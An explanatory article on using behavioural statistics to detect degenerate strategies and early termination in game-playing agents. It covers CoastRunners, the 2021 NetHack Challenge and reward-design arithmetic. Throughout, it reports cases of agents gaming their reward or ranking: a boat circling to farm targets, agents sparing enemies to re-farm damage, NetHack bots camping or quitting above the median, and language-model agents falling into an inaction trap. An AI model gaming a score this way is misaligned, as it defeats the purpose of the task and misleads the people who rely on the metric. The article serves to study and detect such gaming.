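# Detecting degenerate strategies and early termination in game-playing agents from behavioural statistics

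## Why a good score can hide bad play

Researchers use games to train and test artificial agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe a situation and choose an action until play stops. To compare agents, they usually let each one play many times and report a single number, such as the average score or the share of games won. That number makes agents easy to rank but doesn't show how they earned it. One agent may have played through the game as the designers intended, while another may have found a spot where points are easy to collect and stayed there. Behavioural statistics, which are simple counts and measurements of how each play went, can often distinguish these two cases without anyone watching hours of recordings.

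### The CoastRunners boat

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People who play it generally try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect racing ability, and had included the game in an internal benchmark on that basis. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race, it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

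Anyone who saw only the score would have ranked this agent above people. Three more numbers would have corrected the impression:

- Laps completed: at or close to zero for a boat that circles in a lagoon.
- Cause of ending: never "crossed the finish line", so every play had to stop in some other way, for instance when time ran out.
- Targets hit per lap: far above what any normal racer could reach, or impossible to calculate because the boat completed no lap. Dividing by distance covered along the course avoids that difficulty.

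OpenAI's post gives the score comparison but not these counts. Its description of the circling boat leaves little doubt about what they would have been. Recording them requires no expert judgement about racing.

This behaviour depended on the course as well as the scoring rule. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the agent would probably not have learned to circle without the lagoon or with the targets in slightly different places. A designer may therefore miss the shortcut even after reading the scoring rule carefully, which is one reason to measure what agents do.

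### Basic terms

The CoastRunners agent learned by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and training changes the agent so that it collects more reward in total. A policy is the agent's way of choosing an action in each situation. An episode is one play of a game, from the start to whatever ends it. The headline score is the single number people use to rank agents, such as mean or median game score or win rate. The reward and the headline score are often the same quantity, as they were in CoastRunners, but developers can train an agent on one quantity and rank it on another.

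Both are usually proxies, easily measured stand-ins for something the designers care about but cannot measure or reward as easily. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same textbook, Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess agent rewarded for capturing pieces. It might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game, so they advise rewarding it only for winning. The general problem is called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The CoastRunners score measured racing tolerably well when the players were people who wanted to race, but it stopped doing so when training pushed an agent to raise it by any available means.

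Game designers call such a route a degenerate strategy. Salen and Zimmerman (2003), in *Breaking the Rules*, a chapter of their textbook *Rules of Play*, define it as a way of playing that exploits a weakness in a game's design and so guarantees success. Their example is a player who notices that the computer's troops get tangled up in rough terrain and lures them there in every battle. This violates the spirit of the game, but it is not cheating, because the player obeys the rules. Salen and Zimmerman admit that the boundary is fuzzy. When players discovered that they could beat Pac-Man by memorising routes, some objected, while others thought it was a better and more demanding way to play.

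The term "degenerate" may come from mathematics. Skeleton Code Machine's *What is a degenerate game state?*, an article for tabletop game designers, gives this as a likely origin but does not document it. The article compares a degenerate game to a circle of radius zero, which still meets the definition of a circle but has collapsed into a point. A game that has collapsed into a simpler one tends to leave traces in the data, such as a narrow range of actions or the same few locations over and over. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Simulation-based Strategy Analysis*, Zook, Harrison and Riedl (2019) looked for such traces by simulating players of varying skill in a card game and Scrabble. They measured how long games lasted and which actions players used, and they described degenerate strategies as ones in which players always follow "the same rote actions".

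For agents, it works better to define a degenerate strategy somewhat more widely, as play that scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the game or test. The strategy does not have to guarantee success; the circling boat only had to outscore the alternatives tried during training. One common form is farming, in which the agent repeatedly collects points from the same source instead of progressing.

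Early termination means that an episode ends before the agent has used its chance to make progress, because the agent quits, resigns, dies an avoidable death or wrongly declares that it has finished. This can also produce a good score. Researchers who train an agent to escape from a maze often subtract one point for every step it spends inside, to make it hurry. If the maze also had a pit that ended the episode, jumping into it would stop the losses just as finding the exit would. An agent may also fall into the pit because it plays badly, and the average score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

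### Termination and truncation

Researchers distinguish between two ways an episode can stop. Termination is an ending produced within the game or task, such as a win or a death. Truncation is an ending imposed from outside, typically by a limit on the number of steps. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a software library that connects agents to games and other environments, explains the difference with a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line terminates the episode, reckless driving on the last straight is sensible, because the agent loses nothing by finishing at a speed that would wreck the car a moment later. If crossing the line truncates the episode, the same driving is a fault, because training treats the race as though it would have continued, and the agent learns to drive more safely towards the end.

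Older versions of the software reported both kinds of ending through one signal, called "done". According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, most users therefore treated them as the same thing, so the developers replaced the signal with two. A time limit counts as termination if it belongs to the task itself, like the final whistle in a football match, and as truncation if researchers add it for convenience. The distinction matters for evaluation as well as training, because an agent that died at step 5,000 played very differently from one that was still healthy when the experimenters stopped it there, even though their episodes are equally long.

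### Four families of statistics

It helps to sort behavioural statistics into four families, each of which suits a different question.

- Episode length: how long did the agent play before the episode ended? Very short episodes may point to early termination, and very long ones without progress to hiding or farming.
- Depth: how far into the game did the agent get, in levels, stages or milestones?
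- Cause of ending: what stopped the episode? Possible answers include a win, a defeat, a resignation, a forfeit, a limit and a technical failure.
- Resource trajectories: what happened to health, food, money or score at each step along the way?

The last family can show behaviour that totals hide. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles based on the strategy game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to avoid killing these units so that they could let the shields recover and damage them again. Total damage would have looked excellent, but a plot of enemy shield strength over time would have shown the shields repeatedly falling and recovering while the enemy survived.

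Two agents with the same headline score can play very differently. Suppose a dungeon game awards 100 points for each new level after the first and 10 points for each monster killed, and the researchers stop every episode after 5,000 steps. Each agent plays five episodes.

| Statistic | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lowest and highest score | 550 and 1,400 | 980 and 1,030 |
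| Mean episode length, in steps | 1,740 | 5,000 |
| Mean deepest level | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| Mean number of monsters killed | 24 | 94 |
| Cause of ending | killed in all 5 | step limit in all 5 |
| Health during the episode | several steep drops, then zero | never below 80 percent of full |

Agents A and B both score 1,000 points. A earns 760 of them by descending and dies in the attempt every time. B earns 940 of them by killing monsters near the entrance, where little can hurt it, until the researchers stop the episode. If the purpose of the game is to reach the bottom, A is a mediocre player and B barely tries to get there.

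No single row of the table settles this. An evaluator who looked only at causes of ending might prefer B because it never dies, and one who looked only at episode length might prefer it because it lasts longer. B's scores are also more consistent, which evaluators often take as a good sign. B looks suspicious because it combines long episodes, shallow depth, steady health and many kills. This is still only a suspicion, since a cautious player building up strength before a descent could produce the same figures in a game cut off at 5,000 steps.

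### The rules of NetHack

These statistics are hard to apply to NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, because its episodes can be very long, can end in many different ways and rarely end in a win. To win, the player must guide a hero down through more than 50 levels to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, escape from the dungeon, get through five extremely difficult final levels and offer the amulet to a god. Players call this ascension. If the hero dies, the player cannot go back to an earlier position and has to start again on level one. The game generates a new dungeon for each play, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

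The player starts in one of thirteen roles, such as monk, valkyrie, wizard or tourist, which differ in strength and equipment. Hunger limits how long a hero can wait, because one who goes without food for long enough starves. Raymond's *A Guide to the Mazes of Menace*, the handbook that comes with the game, lists hunger statuses from "Satiated" down to "Fainting". Much of what an evaluator needs is already on the screen. According to the handbook, the status lines at the bottom show the current dungeon level, gold, hit points (the amount of damage the hero can still take) and, optionally, the number of turns so far.

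*Scoring*, a chapter of the same handbook, lists experience, loot, the depth explored and the way the game ended as components of the in-game score. A player who quits gets credit for all their gold, while a player who dies gets credit for only about 90 percent of it, so the rules slightly reward leaving early.

A higher score in NetHack does not reliably indicate a better player, even among winners. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, who made the game available to AI researchers in *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), considered ascension, or winning the game, the real goal but thought it out of reach for learning agents in the foreseeable future. In the meantime, they recommended comparing agents by average score over 1,000 episodes. They called the score a sensible proxy for gradual progress but warned that expert players can win while keeping it low. The NetHack wiki on Fandom puts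 the lowest possible score for an ascension at 24,400 points, while Küttler and colleagues cite winning scores in the tens of millions from a public server.

Their first agents show why the other statistics are useful. Monks trained to raise the score reached level 5.4 on average. Monks trained to explore unseen parts of the dungeon scored lower but reached about the same depth, level 5.5, probably because they avoided fights. Scores also varied widely by role. With the same basic training method, the average score was 748 for monks, 573 for valkyries, 314 for wizards and 11 for tourists. An average over all roles can therefore change just because the mix of roles has changed.

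Causes of death can also mislead. Fewer agents starved as training went on, but Küttler and colleagues think this was probably because the agents had learned to descend and fight, and died in combat before they had time to starve, rather than because they had learned to find food. The amount of food eaten over time is more informative. When the researchers rewarded agents for eating, monks and tourists, who start with food, could do well for a while by eating it all at once, at the risk of choking to death. Valkyries had to learn to hunt for food, and they survived longest, at 1,713 steps on average.

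By comparison, experts' successful games usually last tens of thousands of turns. Rewarding ascension alone would give a learning agent almost nothing to learn from, so developers commonly train on the in-game score instead. At the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition for NetHack-playing agents, many high scorers stayed on the early levels killing monsters, according to Dharna and colleagues.

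## What behavioural statistics showed in the 2021 NetHack Challenge

To learn how agents had earned their scores, the organisers of the 2021 NetHack Challenge examined tens of thousands of episodes from the eight best agents. They reported the results in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022). Some agents quit games that were going well, some hardly ever left the top of the dungeon, and many characters died while fainting from hunger. Much of this behaviour follows from how the competition ranked agents.

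### Ranking rules and limits

According to AIcrowd's *NetHack Competition Official Rules*, the organisers ranked entries by games won, then median in-game score, then mean in-game score. They warned that perhaps no agent would win, in which case the median would decide the ranking. The mean could matter only if two agents had the same median, which is unlikely when scores run into the thousands.

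Each episode started with a random character, so every agent had to play all thirteen roles. During the development phase, from June to mid-October 2021, AIcrowd tested each submission on 512 episodes. This gave noisy results. In *Requesting Feedback and Suggestions*, a forum thread that the organiser dipam opened, an entrant complained that one and the same model got medians anywhere from 400 to 500. For the final test, AIcrowd ran up to three submissions per team on 4,096 episodes each and counted the best result. Several limits applied:

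- An agent had to finish all 4,096 episodes within 24 hours.
- No episode could last longer than 30 minutes or, according to AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, the competition's main page, 1,000,000 steps.
- No single action could take longer than 300 seconds.
- An episode ended if the agent had fewer than 1,000 points after 50,000 steps.
- An episode also ended after 10,000 steps in a row that did not advance the game's clock. This limit appears in the official starter kit, which Sorokin's *raph*, the code of one of the finalists, reproduces.

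When a limit stopped an episode, the agent kept the points it had already earned, as if it had died at that moment. NetHack's small bonus for quitting probably mattered little, because AIcrowd counted points up to the end of the episode and left out the adjustments the game makes after a death.

The 1,000-point rule did little to prevent stalling. An agent could satisfy it by earning one point every 50 steps, which a hero can easily do by killing rats and newts near the entrance. After passing 1,000 points, an agent never had to show progress again.

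The 24-hour limit was much tighter than the 30-minute limit on single episodes. An agent that played its 4,096 episodes one after another could spend an average of only 21 seconds on each. Using the full 30 minutes each time would have taken 85 days. Agents could play several games at once, which relaxed the limit, but a long game still used up time that other games might need.

### Results

No agent won any of the evaluation games, which numbered over half a million according to the organisers' website, NetHack Challenge. The median score therefore decided the ranking, and the best median was about 5,300 points. The NetHack community calls a player with fewer than 2,000 points a beginner, and the organisers described the winning result as only just above that standard.

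The winner, AutoAscend, was a symbolic bot, which means it played by hand-written rules instead of using a trained neural network. Symbolic bots took the first three places and neural agents the next three. AutoAscend's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry, RAPH, and its best episode scored about five times as high. RAPH was itself a hybrid, in which a trained network took over when a monster came near and hand-written rules handled eating, exploration and the inventory.

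Some episodes went much better than the median. One in twenty of AutoAscend's valkyries scored more than 30,000 points. About the same share reached dungeon level 10, and about the same share reached experience level 10, though usually not all in the same game. A NetHack player quoted on the website was encouraged to see agents descend more than 20 levels and score over 100,000 points. Most episodes, however, ended near the top of the dungeon.

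### What the organisers plotted

Each finalist made three submissions of 4,096 episodes, for a total of up to 12,288, or fewer where an agent failed to finish. The organisers presented most of the results as box plots, in which a line marks the median, a box covers the middle half of the episodes, and whiskers extend to the 5th and 95th percentiles. They published no tables of the values behind these plots, so a reader can judge the shape of a distribution better than its exact position.

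| Plot | What it displays | What the organisers pointed out |
|---|---|---|
| Score by role | Final scores for each of the thirteen roles | Scores depend heavily on role; the second-placed symbolic and first-placed neural agents show signs of early termination |
| Dungeon levels | Share of episodes that reached each level, overall and by role | Several entries, including the first- and third-placed neural agents, seem to keep to the first level |
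| Episode length | How long episodes lasted | Signs of early termination in the same two agents |
| Gold | Gold collected | Covered by the same remark |
| Experience level | The hero's level at death | Covered by the same remark |
| Armour class | Largest change in the hero's protection during an episode | Can change by accident, for instance when armour gets damaged |
| Cause of death | What killed the hero, and the hero's condition at the time | Many heroes were fainting from hunger or praying |
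| Other events | Starvation, choking, food poisoning, angry gods, dead pets | No comment |

The remark about early termination applies to a whole panel of plots, so it does not establish that gold or experience alone would have shown that the agents were quitting early. Agents that quit should have less of both, since they have less time to collect them. The effect would be harder to see than in the scores, because two heroes with equal scores can have quite different amounts of gold.

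Every finalist's scores depended heavily on its character's role. Barbarians, monks, samurai and valkyries usually had higher medians than healers, rogues, tourists and wizards, and much higher top scores. *Katakomba* (Kurenkov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for AutoAscend from games recorded after the competition. Among characters whose race was human, AutoAscend's median score was 11,964 points for barbarians and 2,043 for healers.

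This gap explains why entrants paid so much attention to weak characters. An agent's median score rises only when some episodes below it improve enough to move above it, so raising a healer's score from 2,000 to 6,000 helps more than raising a valkyrie's from 12,000 to 100,000, which leaves the median unchanged. Some teams responded by building better healers. Kakao Brain, a neural finalist, trained separate agents for healers, rangers, rogues, tourists and wizards, each with its own reward. The healers' reward was based on changes in their hit points, to encourage them to heal themselves. Other agents responded to the same incentive by quitting or avoiding danger.

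### Why stopping early paid

Suppose an agent plays five episodes until it dies, then replays the same five but stops each one as soon as it reaches 6,000 points.

| | Scores | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays on until death | 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 20,000, 60,000 | 5,000 | 17,600 |
| Stops at 6,000 | 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 6,000, 6,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

The mean falls by more than three quarters, but the median does not change. If *m* is the median without stopping and *T* is the score at which the agent stops, the new median is the smaller of *m* and *T*. Stopping therefore leaves the median unchanged as long as *T* is at least *m*, and the agent's designers could estimate *m* from their own test runs or from the development leaderboard.

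Quitting good games early also saves time, which can raise the median indirectly when the overall time limit is tight. If the agent earns 100 points per second throughout, the five full games take 880 seconds and the shortened ones take 200. The designers could use the 680 seconds saved for slower, more careful play in every game, including the weak ones that keep the median low.

An agent that always stops at 6,000 points can never win. The organisers put the lowest possible score for a winning game at 12,200 points, half the figure on the Fandom wiki, and the average for winning human games at 6.98 million. Wins came first in the ranking, so a single one could have beaten every rival's median score. Quitting therefore made sense only for teams that thought a win was out of reach for everyone, which proved correct.

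Competitors discussed this openly. In September 2021, an entrant called jon_grantham started the forum thread *Are the specs for the machine that the evaluations are run on* to ask about speed. Another competitor replied that the time limit allowed only 21,000 to 28,000 steps per game, while his team's games already averaged more than 40,000. He wrote that to maximise the median, the team had to resort to hacks "like quitting after exceeding the median". This competitor was almost certainly Maciej Sypetkowski of AutoAscend, who mentioned in the feedback thread that he had commented on the tight time limits.

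His figures came from the development phase, in which an agent had half an hour for each batch of 128 games. A speed of 1,500 to 2,000 steps per second gives the number of steps he reported. He estimated that an ascension would take about 400,000 steps, so a team attempting one would have to abandon at least 93 percent of its games to leave enough time for the rest. He asked the organisers to raise the limit at least tenfold.

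The organisers kept the limit but stopped counting network delays against the agents. They estimated that this gave a very fast agent about 280,000 steps per game, and about 420,000 in the final test. The higher figure is close to what Sypetkowski thought an ascension required, but only an agent that needs almost no time to choose its moves could reach it. The game itself took only about 15 percent of AutoAscend's running time, and the agent's own calculations took most of the rest.

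His comment also shows that quitting can serve a legitimate aim. A team that hopes to ascend should abandon hopeless games and keep playing the promising ones. A team that cares only about the median should do the reverse, because raising a score that is already above the median doesn't change the median. A team could combine the two aims by stopping most games just above the median and letting a few run on. Most of its scores would then cluster near the median, with a few far above it.

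Recordings of AutoAscend offer a rough check on the arithmetic. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, recorded about 110,000 of its games and compared them with an earlier set of similar size. They ended a game after 1,000 consecutive keypresses without progress, a tenth of what the competition allowed, and they attribute the lower scores in their set to this stricter limit. The mean score was 19 percent lower (8,166 instead of 10,105), but the median was only 5 percent lower (5,147 instead of 5,422). The mean probably fell more because long games produce most of the very high scores and also give an agent more opportunities to reach the limit.

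### A cut-off upper tail

NetHack scores normally have a long upper tail, with a few episodes scoring many times more than the typical one. Stopping at a fixed score removes this tail and leaves those episodes just above the threshold. If an agent stops at 6,000 points and 40 percent of its episodes would have passed that score, every percentile from the 60th upwards is about 6,000. On a box plot, the top of the box and the end of the upper whisker almost meet.

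The pattern is clearer when the data are separated by role. In the recordings that Kurenkov and colleagues summarise, AutoAscend's medians for human samurai, monks, valkyries and barbarians range from 7,850 to 11,964. With a threshold of 6,000, all four medians would fall to about 6,000, so these strong roles would look alike. Weak roles would look normal; the healers' median of 2,043, for example, would not change. The strong roles' episode lengths would also change, because a strong hero reaches the threshold quickly and might finish sooner than a weak one who is still playing below it.

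A simple first check is to divide the mean by the median. In the five-episode example, the ratio drops from 3.5 to 0.8 when the agent starts quitting. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) reports the earlier set of AutoAscend recordings, whose mean is 1.9 times the median. Sypetkowski seems to have used a similar check. He wrote that another team, Panic, was also quitting, "judging from the leaderboard", presumably because its mean was low for its median.

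An agent can have a low ratio without quitting. One that regularly dies at the same obstacle would also have few very high scores. A time limit can also make very high scores rarer, but then episode lengths cluster at the limit while scores remain spread out. The recorded cause of ending would usually distinguish these cases, since a hero who was healthy when play stopped at 6,010 points did not die at an obstacle.

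The organisers' plots show a shortened upper tail for two agents. The organisers inferred from this shape that the agents stopped at "a certain internal score" to save time. The inference is a good one, because the rules rewarded this behaviour and a competitor had described it in public. The organisers could also have looked for the threshold in the source code that entrants had to give them privately, but their report presents only the plots as evidence.

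The forum comment does not establish why those two agents quit, because it came from the AutoAscend team, and the organisers did not name AutoAscend among the agents with signs of early termination. One in twenty of AutoAscend's valkyries also scored above 30,000, which could not have happened if the agent had stopped every game just above a median of 5,300. The team may have dropped the trick after the organisers changed how they counted time, but neither the forum nor the report confirms this.

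### Staying on the top levels

According to the organisers' website, many entrants chose to "camp" in the early stages of the dungeon and kill monsters for points. The plot of dungeon levels supports this, because some agents got beyond the first level in only a few episodes. Those deeper episodes are consistent with camping, since a hero can accidentally fall through a hole or get teleported to another level.

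Depth alone cannot distinguish camping from incompetence, since an agent that dies within minutes does not reach the second level either. Episode length can distinguish them, because a camper survives near the entrance for a long time. In AutoAscend's recordings, for example, human healers, rogues, tourists and wizards typically died on level 1, but only after about 18,000 to 20,000 turns. Expert players often win the whole game in only a few times as many turns. The depth figures refer to the level where the hero died, so some of these heroes may have gone further down and come back.

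The organisers said that agents stayed on the top levels intentionally. That may be right for agents with hand-written exploration rules, such as RAPH, but a neural agent can learn to do this in training without anyone choosing it. Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, which placed third among the neural entries, learned entirely by reinforcement learning. Piterbarg and colleagues later trained networks of the same design to imitate AutoAscend, then trained some of them for score as well.

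| | Mean score | Mean turns | Mean dungeon level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 658 | 5,351 | 1.11 |
| Imitation plus training for score | 1,204 | 8,712 | 1.07 |
| AutoAscend | 8,556 | 19,586 | 3.10 |

Training for score nearly doubled the score and lengthened games by more than 60 percent, but the agents went no deeper. The figures for turns and depth come only from the best-scoring of six training runs, so the small drop in depth means little, but the lack of any increase is more informative. The networks learned to collect more points at the depths they already reached, although they were not instructed to stay there.

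### Deaths while fainting

For most deaths, NetHack records what killed the hero and what condition the hero was in at the time. If a jackal kills a fainting hero, for example, the game records a death by jackal "while fainting". In the organisers' plots, fainting from lack of food was a very common condition. The organisers suggested that camping probably contributed to this, because an agent that does not explore soon runs out of food.

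The suggestion is plausible, but the plots show only that hunger was common. Agents that survive longer also get hungrier, wherever they are, so more fainting could be partly a side effect of better survival. Küttler and colleagues describe the reverse, attributing a fall in starvation to deaths in combat. Both are cases of competing causes of death, where one cause can become more frequent simply because another has become rarer.

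Hand-written rules could have produced the same pattern. AutoAscend ate fresh corpses when it could and ate stored food when it was hungry. It prayed only as a last resort, once the hero was already fainting, and left at least 500 turns between prayers. Under such rules, any hero who ran short of food would spend some time fainting and then praying, even one who was exploring at full speed. Praying was the other condition that the organisers singled out.

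An analyst could use the organisers' recordings to distinguish between these explanations. For one agent playing one role, they would compare episodes of similar length that stayed on level 1 with those that went deeper. If camping causes the hunger, fainting should be more common in the episodes that stayed on level 1. The published plots show depth and cause of death separately, so they do not allow this comparison.

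### Was camping degenerate?

Camping can be defended as following the rules, which asked entrants to complete the game or, failing that, to collect as many points as possible. Caution is also good play for weak characters. A tourist who rushes downstairs usually dies quickly, and the organisers thought that camping "undoubtedly" helped tourists and healers. They continued to support ranking by the median because it favours agents that can play every role.

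However, the purpose of the competition was to make progress towards winning NetHack, and camping does not lead to a win. Early caution is useful if the hero gets stronger and then descends. A hero who stays near the entrance until hunger sets in has used up the food needed for a descent without getting any deeper.

The role-by-role data help to decide between these views. An agent that keeps its tourists and healers on level 1 but sends its valkyries deeper is adapting to the characters it gets. AutoAscend's recordings fit this description fairly well, since its weakest human characters typically died on level 1 and its barbarians, monks, samurai and valkyries on level 4. The need to protect weak heroes does not explain the behaviour of an agent that keeps its valkyries on level 1 too. Such an agent's camping is degenerate in the sense used here, because it scores well while abandoning the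 purpose of the test. It was still a reasonable response to the ranking rules, which are largely at fault.

### Scoring achievements instead

The organisers accepted much of that criticism. They wrote that many teams had pursued points "at the expense of progressing into the dungeon" and suggested that future competitions might give credit for achievements, as the NetHack tournament Junethack does for human players.

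*Dungeons and Data* shows how much the choice of measure matters. Hambro and colleagues compared AutoAscend's recordings with 1.5 million games that people played on a public server between 2009 and 2020.

| | AutoAscend | Human players |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 5,422 | 836 |
| Mean score | 10,105 | 127,218 |
| Finished Sokoban, a set of puzzle levels | 0.17% | 5.93% |
| Entered Gehennom, the lower part of the dungeon | 0.00% | 2.06% |
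| Won the game | 0.00% | 1.46% |

The bot's median score is more than six times the human median, but the people are far ahead on every other measure in the table. The human median is low because many players die early. It would be even lower if the researchers had not excluded games that lasted fewer than 10 turns and ended with the player quitting or escaping. They excluded these because people sometimes start a game and quit at once if they don't like their starting equipment.

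The table also shows a problem with the proposal. At a rate of 0.17 percent, AutoAscend would finish Sokoban in about seven of 4,096 episodes, and it could not reach the other achievements in the table. A ranking based on these achievements alone would have separated the 2021 finalists mostly by luck. It would need earlier milestones that weaker agents can reach, such as the first few dungeon levels. BALROG, a later benchmark for language models, uses a progression score for NetHack. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend a simpler change, which is to report both the score and the level at which the hero died. That would have made camping visible on the 2021 leaderboard, but it would not have shown which agents were quitting.

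## Predicting shortcuts from the scoring rules

Quitting and camping in the NetHack Challenge both followed from the ranking rules and time limits, so the organisers could have predicted them before receiving any submissions. Evaluators can predict shortcuts in most games the same way, using only the rules and some arithmetic. It is best to do this before looking at any data, because evaluators who have already written down what a shortcut would look like are less likely to mistake a chance pattern for one.

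Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight checks for finding flaws in a reward function. They applied them to 19 papers on self-driving cars and found that most of the reward functions, and often all of them, failed the tests in the first three checks. Several of the eight carry over easily to games:

- Preference orderings: take two episodes that everyone would rank the same way, and calculate which one the rules score higher.
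- Indifference points: find the level of risk at which the rules make a gamble and a safe alternative equally good, and ask whether a sensible player would agree.
- Full specification: write down the reward, everything that can end an episode, the length of a time step and how much training discounts later rewards.

To find episodes worth comparing, an evaluator can list every way an episode can end, every source of points that can be used more than once, and every action that loses points or risks death. Each entry suggests a simple strategy that an agent might follow almost exclusively, such as heading for the nearest exit or never taking an action that loses points. The evaluator then estimates what an agent using that strategy would score and compares it with the score for playing as intended.

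### Quitting at once

Training usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor *g*, slightly below 1, for every step the agent has to wait for it. Suppose an agent receives a reward *r* on each step and a bonus *B* for finishing after *k* steps. Playing on is then worth

B·g^k + r(1 − g^k)/(1 − g)

The first term is the bonus, discounted for the delay, and the second is the sum of the step rewards. Quitting immediately is worth zero, so it is the better strategy whenever the expression is negative.

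Without discounting, the expression becomes B + rk. With a penalty of one point per step, a bonus of 50 and a path of 80 steps, playing on is worth 50 − 80 = −30, so the agent does better by quitting. Finishing is better than quitting only if it takes fewer than 50 steps. Discounting strengthens the incentive to quit, because the bonus comes at the end and shrinks more than the penalties do. With *g* = 0.99, playing on is worth about −33, and finishing is better only if it takes 40 steps or fewer.

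Quitting is rarely instant. In the undiscounted example, an agent that has to walk to a pit to end the episode should do so if the pit is less than 30 steps away. The value of *k* also depends on the agent's current skill. An expert who escapes from the maze in 30 steps earns 20 points, while a beginner who needs 400 steps loses 350. A learning agent may therefore discover early that quitting is better and never get enough practice to find out that escaping can score more, so the calculation is worth doing for a weak player as well as a strong one.

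Designers accept this risk because step penalties can speed up learning. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a 1993 result for a simple learning method whose value estimates all start at zero. With a reward only at the goal, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of situations in the task. With a penalty on every step, learning time grows no faster than the number of actions times the square of the number of situations. The result covers tasks that end only at the goal, so the agent cannot escape the penalties by failing.

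### Doing nothing

Some rules deduct points for actions instead of time, so an agent loses nothing by staying inactive. In *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024), the agent has to reach a target with as few calls to a simulator as possible, and it loses one point per call. Under that rule alone, it could get the best possible total, zero, by never calling the simulator and never finishing. The paper therefore adds a penalty for episodes that end without reaching the target. If *L* is the maximum number of calls and the agent has made *l* of them, the penalty is −(L − l) − 1. Since the agent has already lost *l* points, every failure totals −L − 1, one point below the lowest total for a success.

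A penalty of this kind can create a new shortcut. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies simulated pedestrians that lose reward for the energy they use. If walking to the goal takes more energy than standing still until the time limit, standing still can be the best policy. The proposed remedy is a final penalty for pedestrians that have not arrived, based on the energy they would still need. One version estimates that energy from the pedestrian's average speed towards its goal. A pedestrian that had walked away from it would have a negative speed and receive a reward instead of a penalty, so the formula includes a minimum speed.

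In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) found this kind of passivity in language-model agents and called it the "inaction trap". When they penalised bad moves without rewarding success, the success rate fell to zero in every training run. Rewarding success does not always prevent this, because the training method they studied compares several attempts at the same task, and if all of them fail, only the penalties distinguish them. Li and Shi therefore advise designers to penalise specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, since an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking none.

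They also show how to check for the trap by counting productive actions as well as harmful ones. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, their penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. An agent that did nothing would have reduced them even further, but productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13 per episode, so passivity cannot explain the result.

### Farming

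Suppose a game awards 1,000 points for finishing, but the agent can also collect 30 points every 50 steps from a source that never runs out. Over an episode of 5,000 steps, farming this source earns 100 × 30 = 3,000 points, three times as much as finishing. In general, a source that gives *c* points every *m* steps yields *cT/m* points over *T* steps. In this example, farming overtakes finishing after about 1,700 steps, so a shorter episode limit would remove the incentive to farm.

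An agent that farms first and then finishes earns even more. If finishing takes 400 steps, it can farm for 4,600 steps beforehand, for a total of 3,760 points. A high win rate therefore does not rule out farming, though wins that regularly come just before the step limit would be a warning sign.

The discount factor can change the answer in either direction:

| Discount factor | Farming for 5,000 steps | Finishing after 400 steps |
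|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 581 | 670 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 18 |

With a discount factor of 0.999, the later rewards from farming add little, so finishing gives the higher return. With a factor of 0.99, the finish is too far away to add much, and farming again gives the higher return. The training discount is the better guide to what a learning agent will do. For agents with hand-written rules, the undiscounted sum is more useful, because their designers usually aim directly for the headline score.

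Whether a source of reward runs out often depends on details that the scoring rules leave out, such as the reappearing targets in CoastRunners. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that earned rewards in Pokémon Red for seeing unfamiliar screens. It stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept changing the screen. Its developer solved the problem by requiring screens to differ more to earn the reward.

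### What an ending is worth

An agent receives no reward after an episode ends, so learning methods normally give the final state a value of zero. Ending an episode early therefore lowers the agent's total reward if every remaining step would give a positive reward, and raises it if every remaining step would give a negative one. Adding a constant *c* to the reward for each step changes an episode's undiscounted total by *c* times its length. This does not change which policy is best when all episodes are equally long, but it can when the agent can affect how long they last.

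In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove an extreme version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions, and show that this is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever. The agent avoids actions that are certain to kill it if rewards are never negative, but takes such an action whenever one is available if rewards are always negative. Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently.

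The problem is easy to miss when nobody has deliberately chosen the sign of the reward. In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's recorded play, often without access to the game's own score. One popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability *D* that a given action came from the expert. Some versions reward the agent with −log(1 − *D*), which is always positive, and others with log(*D*), which is always negative. Both rewards rise with *D*, but the first favours long episodes and the second favours short ones.

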